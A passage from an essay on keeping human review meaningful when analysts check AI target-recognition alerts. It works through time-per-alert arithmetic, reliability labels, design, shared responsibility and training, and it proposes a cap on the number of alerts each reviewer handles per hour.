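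Uniformity becomes an advantage once someone finds the fault, because engineers can correct every copy at once, while retraining hundreds of analysts takes much longer. Analysts also make the same mistakes when they rely on the same outdated database. So the reply is strongest for a new system with undiscovered faults, and weaker for a thoroughly tested one.

### Which alternatives give people time

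A rule could require tested reliability under stated conditions instead of an explanation. A label might come with the note "wrong on 1 in 200 daylight desert images in testing". The analyst would check whether the image fits those conditions, which is much easier than working out why the classifier chose the label.

This could free up time. Suppose 80 of the 120 alerts in an hour fit the tested conditions and the analyst spends 10 seconds confirming that for each one. The other 40 alerts then get

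(3,600 − 80 × 10) / 40 = 70 seconds

each, enough to identify a vehicle from scratch, which takes 63. The price is that the analyst would approve about two wrong labels every five hours among the alerts that got only a quick look. That may be acceptable for deciding which images deserve a closer look, but probably not for approving strikes, where the law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify each target. An enemy who learned the conditions could also place decoys that meet them.

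Amoroso and colleagues also recommend measures on design, divided responsibility and training. These could reduce errors, but their effect on time depends on how an organisation uses them.

Designers can give people more time, for instance by holding back each alert until the analyst has finished the previous one. But an army that buys the software for its speed may ask the designers to remove this delay.

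Dividing responsibility can leave each person less time per decision. If two analysts split a queue of 180 alerts an hour, each has 40 seconds per alert. If both must review every alert, each has only 20 seconds, which is too short for the 25-second check. Each might also assume that the other had looked properly. The army could avoid this by having one analyst check the vehicle and the other check for civilians, provided that each task fits into 20 seconds.

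Training shortens the check. An analyst who learned to compare the pictures in 10 seconds instead of 17 would need 18 seconds in total and could keep up with 180 alerts an hour. But the army might then raise the pace to 240 an hour, which leaves 15 seconds for each alert, so the analyst would fall behind again.

None of these measures secures time unless someone also limits the pace. The demand for a speed within users' cognitive capacities could become a rule that no reviewer handles more alerts per hour than

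3,600 / (r + v + a)

where r, v and a are again the seconds needed to read the display, check the answer and enter a decision. For a 25-second check, the limit is 144. An inspector could verify compliance from the number of alerts, the number of reviewers on duty and a test of how long checks take. If the difficult cases take 35 seconds and come in long runs, the limit should be closer to 100.

Such a cap wouldn't help a Patriot crew that has a minute to decide whether to fire, but it would suit much of the work on target lists, where the army sets the pace. A commander with one analyst and 180 alerts an hour would have to find a second analyst or leave 36 alerts for later.
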